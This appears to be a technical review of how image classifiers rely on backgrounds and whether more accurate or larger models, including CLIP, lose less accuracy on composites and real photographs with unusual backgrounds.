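They call one of these *geometric skew*. When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, long training moves it towards the "max-margin" solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. In real image data, fitting more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult cases. Classifying every cow and camel by shape therefore takes large weights. The weights can be smaller if the classifier uses the background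 for the typical pictures and adds just enough weight on shape to correct the few cows on sand and camels on grass.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the background's weight. Let *r* be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If the background's value is 1 or −1, its weight is roughly between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. For *r* = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so swapping grass for sand lowers a cow's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a score of 1 into an error. For *r* = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

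The other cause, *statistical skew*, comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, all examples affect the weights about equally. If the background agrees with the class in 90% of pictures, the other 10% cancel only part of the effect, and the background's weight grows 0.8 times as fast as the object's (when background and object are each coded as 1 or −1). Later training can undo this, but the examples have less effect as the errors shrink. The background's share of the score falls in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so halving the share reached after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

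To separate the two causes, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced set of handwritten digits with an artificial background signal and duplicated the pictures in which the signal agreed with the class until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, so any added reliance on the background must come from statistical skew. A neural network trained on the duplicated set was more vulnerable when the signal changed. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even a network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust, and the researchers suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

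The clearest figures for geometric skew come from a task without images, predicting obesity from 20 facts about a person. A linear classifier trained on the original data got every test case right and gave almost no weight to whether the person used public transport. The researchers then selected training data in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The new classifier was right for 99.5% of test cases where the two agreed but only 57.2% where they disagreed, even though the other facts were still enough to get every case right.

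Several later studies found that how much a model relies on a signal depends on the signal's size as well as how well it predicts the class. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always matched the label. A second was ten times as large but matched it only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right by using the large input for most and memorising noise for the exceptions. Its accuracy was below 40% when the large input matched the label only 10% of the time.

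*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the max-margin problem to show that the penalty for relying on a pattern is divided by how much that pattern varies across the training data. Patterns that vary a lot are therefore penalized less. "Whitening" rescales the data so that all patterns vary equally. In the paper's tests, this made classifiers more robust without any information about which patterns were spurious.

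This may matter for backgrounds, because they often cover more of the picture than the object does. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. They also trained networks on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, and the background influenced the answers more than it would in a statistically optimal classifier. Making the bird larger or removing the background's colour reduced this excess influence.

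In the two-signal model, relying too much on the background is hard to detect with an ordinary test. Suppose Model B gives the background three times its best weight. Its accuracy drops from 99.5% to 99.1% on matching backgrounds, but from 98.7% to 92.8% on conflicting ones. Its background-only accuracy does not change, because the background signal is then the only input, and tripling it does not change its sign. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor background-only accuracy can therefore replace a test with conflicting backgrounds.

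None of these theories directly predicts that more accurate networks will have smaller gaps, but geometric skew suggests one possible reason they might. If a better network represents objects so that awkward cases need little extra weight, *r* is close to 1 and the background's weight has to be small. This remains a conjecture, because Nagarajan and colleagues did not compare stronger and weaker networks in this way. In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, deeper networks relied more on the easier clue, which suggests the opposite. But those networks were small and simple, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers.

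### What the additive model leaves out

The two-signal model assumes that a classifier adds object and background evidence. Some systems are built to do this. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) describes one that adds the scores of separate object and background classifiers, with weights that can vary by class.

Ordinary networks may come close to the additive model. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the results. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among its top five 87.6% of the time. They also tested whether covering several patches at once changes an ordinary network's score by the sum of the changes from covering each patch alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16, an older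 network, for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. The additive model may therefore fit worst for the more accurate networks, whose robustness it is supposed to explain.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tests more directly whether networks add their descriptions of the object and the background. It compares a network's internal description of a composite image, which is a long list of numbers, with the sum of its descriptions of the object and the background. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored between 0.63 and 0.75, while CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from images paired with text, scored about 0.8 and 0.9. These scores are hard to interpret because, if the descriptions of the object and background were at right angles, a network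 that ignored the background would still score 0.71. The ImageNet networks' scores are therefore weak evidence that they add the two descriptions.

A network can also detect evidence for the correct object but fail to use it in its final answer. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as patches and collects the results in a summary. In some of its errors on composites, many patches still indicated the correct class, but the final answer was a different one. A correction based on the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the images used to develop it. In the two-signal model, such errors would look like weak object evidence, even though the evidence was present in the patches.

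A single value of *b* also hides differences between classes. *Noise or Signal* and similar studies report averages, but *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that spurious features help with some classes and hurt with others. A network could therefore improve like Model B on ships and like Model C on fish, and its average gap would not show either pattern.

Finally, a real photograph contains many misleading clues, which may point to different classes. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a brown dog on grass, classified by models that have learned to associate brown fur with camels and grass with cows. One model uses shape and background and gives "dog" a score of 0.4 and "cow" 0.6. Another uses shape and fur and gives "dog" 0.4 and "camel" 0.6. Both are wrong, but averaging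 their scores gives the right answer, with 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 each for "cow" and "camel". Lin and colleagues also found that averaging the weights of two real networks produced a network that correctly classified many images both had got wrong.

A network that uses more spurious clues could therefore be harder to mislead, even if it gets no better evidence from the object itself. Using more clues probably helps less on ImageNet-9's composites, because each background comes from a single photograph whose colours, textures and scenery tend to suggest the same wrong class.

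## Does the pattern hold for newer classifiers and harder composites?

The classifiers in Xiao and colleagues' main table reach at most 80.0% on ImageNet, and much of the narrowing of their gaps could be a ceiling effect. Three newer studies allow a better test because they cover more recent designs, some with ImageNet accuracies well above 85%. One of these studies uses composites so hard that even the best classifiers get only about 60% right, so a ceiling effect is unlikely there.

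### Hard backgrounds chosen by other classifiers

In a November 2026 study, Li asked whether backgrounds that are hard for some classifiers are also hard for others. The objects and backgrounds come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The study uses eight kinds of object (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight kinds of background (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds), with 100 examples of each kind. A classifier is right if it gives more total probability to the ImageNet classes for the correct object than to the classes for any of the other seven objects.

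A *pairing* gives each kind of object a different background, for example trucks on sea and cats on grass. There are 8!, or 40,320, possible pairings, which all combine the same objects and backgrounds in different ways. Li ranked the 40 classifiers by ImageNet accuracy, divided them into pairs of neighbours and flipped a coin to send one of each pair to a selection half and the other to an evaluation half. Li measured the selection half's accuracy on all 64 combinations of object and background, and used the results to find the pairing with the lowest average accuracy. Li then tested the evaluation half on that pairing and on 200 random ones.

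On the photographs used to choose the pairing, the evaluation half was 7.4 percentage points less accurate on the hardest pairing than on random ones. This figure is probably too large, because the pairing was the worst of 40,320 candidates and its low accuracy is partly due to chance. When Li allowed for the search, the lower bound on the drop fell to 1.3 points, below the 3-point margin set in advance. The better evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs, where mean accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2.

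On the new photographs, two combinations account for about 4.6 points of the 6.6-point drop, which is averaged over eight objects. Compared with random backgrounds, buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 22.9 points, and sea lowered accuracy on trucks by 13.9 points. When Li removed both objects and both backgrounds, the remaining combinations lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of only 0.6.

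The hardest backgrounds are not always the rarest. In COCO, 37% of the photographs with an airplane also show a building, while only 2% of those with a truck show the sea. The scoring may also matter, since dogs, which were hardly affected by any background, correspond to 118 ImageNet classes and airplanes to just one. But trains also correspond to one class and were barely affected, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

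None of the 64 combinations reliably raised the selection half's accuracy above its level for the same objects on plain grey. Even for airplanes, sky lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and clouds by 4.2. A suitable background helps in ordinary photographs, but pasting one in did not help here.

### What pasting does to a picture

*Pasting artefacts* are features of a composite caused by cutting and pasting the object rather than by the choice of background. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) describes the usual ones. The object may be lit from a different direction than the scene, shadows may be inconsistent, colours may change abruptly at the object's edge, and the object's size or perspective may be wrong for the scene.

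Li's check for such effects pastes each object back onto its own surroundings. A classifier passes if its net change is at most 8 correct answers in 800. Of the 20 evaluation classifiers, 18 passed on the first set of photographs and 14 on the new set. Four of the six that failed on the new set became more accurate after pasting. The largest change was 17 images, or about 2%.

The check measures only the net change in correct answers, so gains and losses can offset each other. On the first set, PoolFormer-S24 lost 15 correct answers and gained 22. It passed with a net gain of 7, although its answer had changed for 53 objects.

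An object pasted back where it came from also keeps its original light and shadow, so the check covers blending and resizing but not the mismatches that appear only on a new background. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) uses the same kind of control to test whether software for detecting replaced backgrounds is only detecting the processing.

Random pairings also put objects on foreign backgrounds, so comparing against them deals with part of the remaining problem. Mismatched lighting could explain the drop only if it were worse in the hardest pairing, for example if airplanes looked especially out of place on buildings. The objects' outlines seem to matter little. Blurring the edges reduced the drop from 6.5 to 6.2 points for all 20 evaluation classifiers, and trimming them by one pixel raised it from 6.6 to 6.8 points for the 14 that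 had passed.

### More accurate classifiers lose less

Every evaluation classifier that passed the check was less accurate on the hardest pairing than on random ones, although on each set of photographs three of the drops could be due to chance. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the drop was −0.91 on the first set and −0.80 on the new one, where −1 would mean that ranking the classifiers by drop exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy.

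On the new photographs, VGG-16 (73.4% on ImageNet) lost 11.5 points and MobileNetV3-Small (67.6%) lost 8.5, while MaxxViT-V2 (86.6%) lost 2.4. EVA Giant, the most accurate classifier (88.9%), lost 4.6 points, while the less accurate FocalNet-B (83.8%) lost only 1.8.

A ceiling effect can't explain this trend. Averaged over all 64 combinations, the classifiers that passed the check on the new photographs were right between 31% and 59% of the time, a range in which differences on the probit scale are nearly proportional to differences in percentage points. On the probit scale, Li's accuracies drop by 0.24 for MobileNetV3-Small and 0.11 for EVA Giant, and the drop has a rank correlation of about −0.85 with ImageNet accuracy. Much of the narrowing in ImageNet-9 disappeared on this scale, so Li's results are better evidence that more accurate classifiers cope better with misleading backgrounds.

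Training data could explain some of the difference. The 15 evaluation classifiers trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet lost 7.2 points on the new photographs, relative to the average over all 64 combinations. The five trained on additional images lost 4.6 points. These five include the four most accurate classifiers in the evaluation half, so the effects of accuracy and extra data are hard to separate. But the trend also holds among the 15 classifiers without extra data, where the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the drop is also about −0.85, based on the drops Li reports for each classifier.

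The hardest pairing changed the size of the differences between classifiers more than their order. On the new photographs, one classifier was reliably more accurate than the other across all combinations in 79 of 91 pairs. A few of these leads changed direction on the hardest pairing, but none met Li's criterion for a reversal. ReXNet-R, for example, led FocalNet-B by 2.1 points overall but trailed it by 3.8 points on the hardest pairing. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy, on the probit scale, was 0.93 for accuracy on the hardest pairing and 0.87 for accuracy across all combinations.

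Li fixed the pairing, the 3-point margin, the main comparison on new photographs and the tests for changes in order before seeing the results they concerned. The other analyses came after Li had seen the results from both sets of photographs. These include:

- the rank correlations between ImageNet accuracy and the drop
- the breakdown by object and the removal of airplanes and trucks
- the comparison by training data
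- the tests with blurred and trimmed edges.

The finding that more accurate classifiers lose less accuracy is therefore exploratory, but correlations this strong are unlikely to arise by chance among 14 or 18 classifiers, and Xiao and colleagues reported the same trend six years earlier. A more serious limitation is that airplanes and trucks account for so much of the drop that the correlation may largely reflect how well each classifier recognises airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

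Li's study tests only the second half of the 2020 claim, because it does not measure how well classifiers do on backgrounds alone.

### Backgrounds at increasing distance from the object

Bersch and colleagues tested both newer classifiers and harder composites, also in November 2026. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, grades each composite by how different the object's class is from the class the background came from. For example, replacing a bird with a television creates a larger mismatch than replacing it with another bird.

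The measure of difference comes from classifiers themselves. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class. It multiplies this list by its internal description of the image to get the score for that class, so classes with similar weights get similar scores. For two lists *u* and *v*, the distance is

1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the ImageNet classes from nearest to farthest.

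They tested 35 models on 953,862 composites, which combined objects from 918 classes with 260 backgrounds. Every model was less accurate on the 25 farthest ranks than on the 25 nearest, by about 9 to 19 percentage points depending on the model and 14.5 on average. According to the fitted slopes, going from the nearest rank to the farthest lowers the odds of a correct answer by about 24% for the least affected model and 38% for the most affected.

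Pasting artefacts do not seem to explain the decline. The software chose each object's position and initial size without regard to distance, and none of the 18 properties the researchers measured had a correlation larger than 0.027 with distance. After they adjusted for position, size and the difficulty of individual objects and backgrounds, the average decline was still 9.9 points. In a separate sample, adjusting for abrupt changes in brightness and colour at the object's edge made almost no difference. The researchers could not rule out that some objects look wrong in some scenes for reasons unrelated to their class, such as perspective.

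The additive model gives one reason to expect such a decline. If a background pushes a network's internal representation towards the background's class, it also raises the scores of other classes with similar weights, which helps the network recognise objects from nearby classes but not distant ones. The result therefore depends on using a measure of distance that reflects how classifiers relate the classes. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance by links in WordNet or by the similarity of example photographs, accuracy fell and then rose again as distance increased.

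The decline is also an average over backgrounds, and for 76 of the 260, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Nature scenes mostly hurt recognition of distant objects, while the exceptions were more often indoor scenes or other human settings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that human settings may suit a broader range of objects, but they did not test this.

### Do more accurate models have flatter declines?

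In the paper's tables, six networks from the older ResNet and EfficientNet families lost 17.2 points on average, while 21 models from other families, including BEiT and ConvNeXt, lost 13.3. BEiT is a type of vision transformer, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers. The BEiT and ConvNeXt families both include very accurate models, so the difference fits the 2020 claim, but the second group also contains two older Inception networks and CLIP.

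The vision transformers allow a closer comparison because they share a basic design. On distances taken from other classifiers, the small ViT-S/16 lost 14.2 points, the medium-sized ViT-B/16 lost 8.8 and the large ViT-L/16 lost 9.4. Their accuracies on a sample of the composites were 46.3%, 57.2% and 58.7%, respectively. The two larger models were more accurate than the small one and declined less. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain their smaller declines, because their accuracies are so close to 50%. But ViT-L/16 was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16 and declined slightly more. ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 also had similar declines, of 10.5 and 10.9 points.

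When the object was missing, BEiT and ConvNeXt models had the highest background-only accuracy, while CLIP and the older convolutional networks scored lower. The best models included the missing object's label in their top five answers up to about 40% of the time.

Bersch and colleagues do not list ImageNet accuracies, but other sources place these two families among the most accurate. Hugging Face's *Searching for better (Full) ImageNet ViT Baselines* gives 86.6% for a version of ConvNeXt-L and 84.5% to 85.1% for two versions of ViT-B/16. Among Li's 40 classifiers, BEiT-3 Large and ConvNeXt-XL rank second and third, with 87.5% and 87.0%. More accurate families therefore seem to get more class information from backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues found in 2020. However, these versions of BEiT-3 Large and both ConvNeXt models were also trained on a larger ImageNet collection of about 22,000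 classes, which may have taught them more about scenes.

### When the patches find the object but the answer is wrong

Bersch and colleagues examined the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. They applied the network's last step to each patch to see which label it would produce on its own. Their aim was to find errors in which the patches produced the right label but the summary used for the final answer did not.

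An error counts as *found but lost* if at least 20 of the 196 patches yield the correct class but the final answer is wrong. These errors occurred on 14.1% of the 75,000 composites in this part of the study and accounted for about a third of all errors. The correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, most often in second place.

In clear successes, the number of patches that predicted the correct class grew from about 2 to 142 as the image passed through the layers. The objects cover only about a tenth of the picture on average, so many of those patches must have got class information from elsewhere in the picture. In found-but-lost errors, the number reached only about 54. The patches kept moving towards the correct class in the last layer, but the summary moved away from it.

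To test whether such errors can be undone, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes swaps the network's first and second answers. It makes the swap when three conditions hold:

- the two scores are close
- the two classes are far apart on the distance scale
- the patches naming the second answer form a tighter cluster than those naming the first.

The rule is based on the idea that an object occupies one place in the picture, while evidence from a background tends to be scattered. It corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but made 456 correct answers wrong, which gives the net gain of 5.7 percentage points. When Bersch and colleagues applied the rule to four other transformers without retuning it, accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

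Most of the decline with distance comes from images where few patches are classified as the object, rather than from these errors. The errors also do not become steadily rarer in stronger models. They occurred in 5.7% of composites for ViT-S/16, 14.1% for ViT-B/16 and 8.2% for ViT-L/16. ViT-S/16, the weakest of the three, has the fewest because it more often fails to detect the object at all.

### ImageNet-BG

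In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) compared 13 models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on the same objects with new backgrounds. The "abstract" backgrounds include white, black and random noise, and the "real" ones come from existing photograph collections. The table shows accuracies in percent for all classes, with models ordered by accuracy on unaltered photographs. The last two columns are in percentage points, and the last one shows how much lower accuracy is on real backgrounds than on abstract ones.

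| Model | Unaltered | Abstract | Real | Loss on real | Real vs abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1 | 37.9 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 5.2 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 74.5 | 62.9 | 57.7 | 16.8 | 5.2 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8 | 60.9 | 51.5 | 24.3 | 9.4 |
| VGG 19 | 76.3 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| RegNetY 800MF | 78.5 | 65.0 | 59.2 | 19.3 | 5.8 |
| Inception V3 | 79.0 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| ResNet 152 | 80.6 | 69.5 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 3.1 |
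| ViT L | 81.8 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 18.0 | 6.6 |
| EfficientNet B3 | 82.8 | 73.4 | 68.4 | 14.4 | 5.0 |
| SwinV2 B | 83.6 | 75.1 | 70.8 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| EfficientNet V2M | 84.3 | 76.2 | 72.3 | 12.0 | 3.9 |
| MaxViT T | 84.5 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt L | 84.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 | 9.5 | 4.2 |

Models that are more accurate on unaltered photographs generally lose less accuracy on real backgrounds. The rank correlation between original accuracy and the loss is −0.89, but there are large exceptions. MobileNet V3 and VGG 19 have almost the same original accuracy, but MobileNet V3 loses 8.2 points more. ViT L also loses more than VGG 19, although its original accuracy is 5.5 points higher.

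The trend remains on the probit scale but is weaker in places. The loss falls from 0.65 for AlexNet to 0.34 for ConvNeXt L. However, it stays at about 0.47 between ShuffleNet V2 and EfficientNet B3, even though accuracy on unaltered images rises by 8.3 points.

ImageNet-BG has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so this loss combines the effect of a misleading background with any damage from pasting and the loss of helpful scenery. The abstract backgrounds provide a partial control because they use the same cut-out objects but contain no scene that could suggest another class. AlexNet already loses 20.2 of its 25.4 points on them.

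The extra loss from real backgrounds, in the last column, is much less closely related to accuracy on unaltered images. The correlation is only −0.27, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Much of the better models' advantage therefore comes from recognising a cut-out object on any strange background.

Some of the objects do not survive being cut out. Accuracy on neck braces falls from 73.7% to 0.4% on real backgrounds, probably because a neck brace is hard to recognise without a neck. Piekarek and Szyc therefore had people rate how well each class survives the change of background. In the best-rated classes, ConvNeXt L loses only 4.9 points. (The 6.4 points in the paper's abstract match the average for classes with the two highest ratings.)

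In these best-rated classes, the extra loss from real backgrounds falls more clearly as accuracy rises, from 8.0 points for AlexNet to 3.4 for ConvNeXt L. The correlation is −0.60, which is barely statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence for the 2020 claim is therefore stronger when the test excludes objects that can't be recognised without their surroundings.

A new background can raise accuracy. Averaged over the models, accuracy on hooks rises from 35.9% to 44.7% on real backgrounds and to 67.3% on abstract ones. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so cutting out the hook may help by removing other things that a classifier might name instead.

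### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, changing the background lowers the average accuracy of every model, including the newest and most accurate. The more accurate models usually lose less. This trend is clearest in Li's study and visible in ImageNet-BG. Bersch and colleagues' tabulated figures suggest the same trend but are inconclusive.

ConvNeXt is the clearest example of the combination Xiao and colleagues described. In Bersch and colleagues' tests, it is one of the two families that do best on backgrounds alone. In ImageNet-BG, ConvNeXt L loses the least accuracy when the background changes. In Li's study, ConvNeXt-XL lost 2.8 points on the new photographs, less than half the average loss of the models used for evaluation. But it was one of the models used to choose the pairing, and pasting changed its accuracy slightly too much for it to pass the check.

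Large vision transformers fit the pattern less well. ViT-L/16 has one of the flatter declines among the eight individual models in Bersch and colleagues' comparison, but ViT L has one of the larger losses in ImageNet-BG. Models with the same name can differ in training data and procedure, so the two studies may have used different versions.

The sizes of the losses can't be compared between studies. Li compares hard backgrounds with random ones, Bersch and colleagues compare near backgrounds with distant ones, and Piekarek and Szyc compare composites with untouched photographs. ResNet-152 lost 14.2 points in ImageNet-BG, while ResNet-50's background gap in ImageNet-9 was 6.0 points. This does not mean that ResNet-152 is more easily misled, because its loss includes the effect of pasting, which the background gap largely leaves out.

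## Does it hold in real photographs and for models trained on image and text?

Composites separate an object from its background, but they are artificial. Most of the classifiers in the studies so far also learned from ImageNet's labels, whereas CLIP and similar models learn from web images paired with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP turns the photograph and one caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a flamingo", into lists of numbers. It then chooses the caption whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's, meaning the smallest angle between the two.

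### Animals in usual and unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test for CLIP from real photographs. They suspected that existing robustness tests, designed around ImageNet models, missed the correlations that CLIP learns from web data. Their test set, CounterAnimal, comes from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. For each animal, they collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs and removed by hand those that were mislabelled or damaged, or in which the animal was small or mostly hidden. They then labelled each background as one of 14 kinds, such as water, snow or grass.

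Next, they used a single CLIP model to decide which photographs to keep. It was ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained on about 400 million captioned web images from LAION-400M. The model classified each photograph into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became that animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

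The model used to select the photographs was right on 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The *drop* is accuracy on the easy group minus accuracy on the hard group, averaged over the kinds of animal. It resembles the background gap, except that the two groups contain different photographs of different individual animals.

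The hard backgrounds do tend to be rarer. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same project, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the top results. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, and the hard one for seven. The arctic fox is one of those seven, with 23 photographs on snow (easy) and 26 on grass (hard).

### Larger models lose less

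Wang and colleagues tested many CLIP models on these photographs. The table shows the six trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion images. In each model's name, the letters give its size, from B (the smallest) to bigG, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the drop on the probit scale.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Probit drop |
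|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 0.54 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 0.45 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 0.49 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 0.42 |

From the first row to the last, the drop shrinks by 56% when measured in percentage points and by 35% on the probit scale, so the ceiling effect explains only part of the decrease. OpenAI's own CLIP models show a similar trend. Among the ResNets, the drop falls from 23.3 points for the smallest to 13.5 points for the largest.

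The first row exaggerates the trend, though. ViT-B/32 has the same design as the model used to select the photographs, so it probably fails on many of the same ones. Wang and colleagues left this design out when they drew conclusions about size. ViT-B/32 also differs from ViT-B/16 mainly in its coarser patches, not its size. If the comparison starts from ViT-B/16 instead, the probit drop falls by 23%.

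More training data helped much less. LAION-2B has about five times as many images as LAION-400M, but the drop for ViT-B/16 was 20.0 points when trained on LAION-2B and 20.9 when trained on LAION-400M. For ViT-L/14, the drops were 16.0 and 17.6 points. The selection may explain part of even these small improvements, because the model used for it was trained on LAION-400M.

Filtering the data made more difference. ViT-L/14 lost 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B, a collection from which researchers removed many image-caption pairs that matched poorly, even though it is only about half the size of LAION-2B. The improvement is smaller on the probit scale, where the drop shrank from 0.50 to 0.40. With DFN-2B, another filtered collection, the probit drop was 0.47. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data matters more than the amount.

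Every CLIP model in the table, including the largest, still loses more than 10 points. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found in *From What to How* that larger CLIP models also respond to unexpected cues, such as text in the image or the wrong sense of an ambiguous word.

### Are ImageNet models more robust than CLIP?

Wang and colleagues also tested 15 models trained on ImageNet and were surprised to find that they usually lost less accuracy than CLIP models. Among the ImageNet models, the more accurate a model was on the easy photographs, the less it tended to lose (rank correlation −0.97). AlexNet lost 20.3 points, for example, while ConvNeXt-L lost 7.7.

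This trend is the closest test of the 2020 claim in real photographs, because the groups were chosen using a CLIP model rather than any of the 15 models tested. On the probit scale, the drop shrinks from 0.51 for AlexNet to 0.34 for ConvNeXt-L. Most of that improvement comes from the stronger models. The VGG networks, the three smallest ResNets and ViT-B/32 all have drops between 0.47 and 0.50, although their accuracy on easy photographs ranges from 73% to 81%.

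The comparison between ImageNet models and CLIP is much less fair. Wang and colleagues chose the hard photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, and other CLIP models are likely to fail on many of them too because they learned from similar data. ImageNet models learned from different data and have different weaknesses, which the photographs were not chosen to expose.

In an appendix to the same paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The hard backgrounds were often different from those in the original set. For ostriches, the hard background changed from water to rock, and for box turtles it changed from bare earth to water. The table gives the drops in percentage points for four designs, each trained both by OpenAI as a CLIP model and on ImageNet.

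| Design | CLIP, original set | ImageNet, original set | CLIP, CounterAnimal-I | ImageNet, CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

When the background changes, all four ImageNet models lose less accuracy than their CLIP counterparts in the original CounterAnimal set but more in CounterAnimal-I. The reversal is largest for ResNet-50. However, the CounterAnimal-I photographs were selected using the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which inflates that model's drop.

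The reversal is clearer between models with similar accuracy on easy photographs. In the original set, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both get about 85% of the easy photographs right, but the CLIP model loses 15.1 points and the ImageNet model 10.0. In CounterAnimal-I, the same CLIP model and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 both get about 82% right, but the CLIP model loses 14.1 points and the ResNet 22.9. Neither set can show which kind of training makes models rely more on backgrounds, because each mainly shows that models have trouble where a similar model does.

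The training method may matter little. Wang and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, once with CLIP's method of matching images to descriptions and once with ordinary labels. When the usual pairing of colour and digit no longer held, both sets of networks lost similar amounts of accuracy. This suggests the differences between CLIP models and models trained on labels come largely from their training data, though coloured digits are far simpler than photographs.

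CounterAnimal-I also allows a check on the size trend among CLIP models, because they had no part in the selection here. For the six LAION-2B models, in the same order as before, the drops are 19.7, 16.5, 15.8, 12.7, 16.3 and 12.4 points. On the probit scale they are 0.51, 0.43, 0.47, 0.43, 0.54 and 0.45, with no steady decline. The larger CLIP models still lose fewer points, but the ceiling effect could explain why on these photographs. The trend among ImageNet models holds up better, as their probit drop in CounterAnimal-I falls from 0.71 for AlexNet to 0.53 for ConvNeXt-L.

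The wording of the caption also affects the result. Wang and colleagues selected the photographs using the caption "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When they averaged across 80 differently worded captions instead, the drop for the model used in the selection shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. Some photographs were apparently hard only for that model with that caption.

### How much of the drop comes from the background?

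All of this assumes that the drop measures the effect of the background. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, still uses CounterAnimal and attributes the drop to CLIP relying partly on the background. But other things change along with the background, as they do in the camera-trap photographs. One is pose, since a flamingo against the sky is probably flying and one in water is probably standing.

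Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested the assumption by removing the backgrounds. They cut out the animal with a segmentation model, which divides an image into separate objects, and placed it on plain grey. They then cropped the picture around the animal and enlarged the result. If backgrounds caused the whole drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs, the two sets should now be about equally difficult. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained.

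They repeated the test with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline of the object as an extra input but still receives the background. The outline raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.4% on easy photographs and from 62.0% to 69.2% on hard ones, but the gap between the two only shrank from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence than the test with grey backgrounds, because AlphaCLIP may still use the background.

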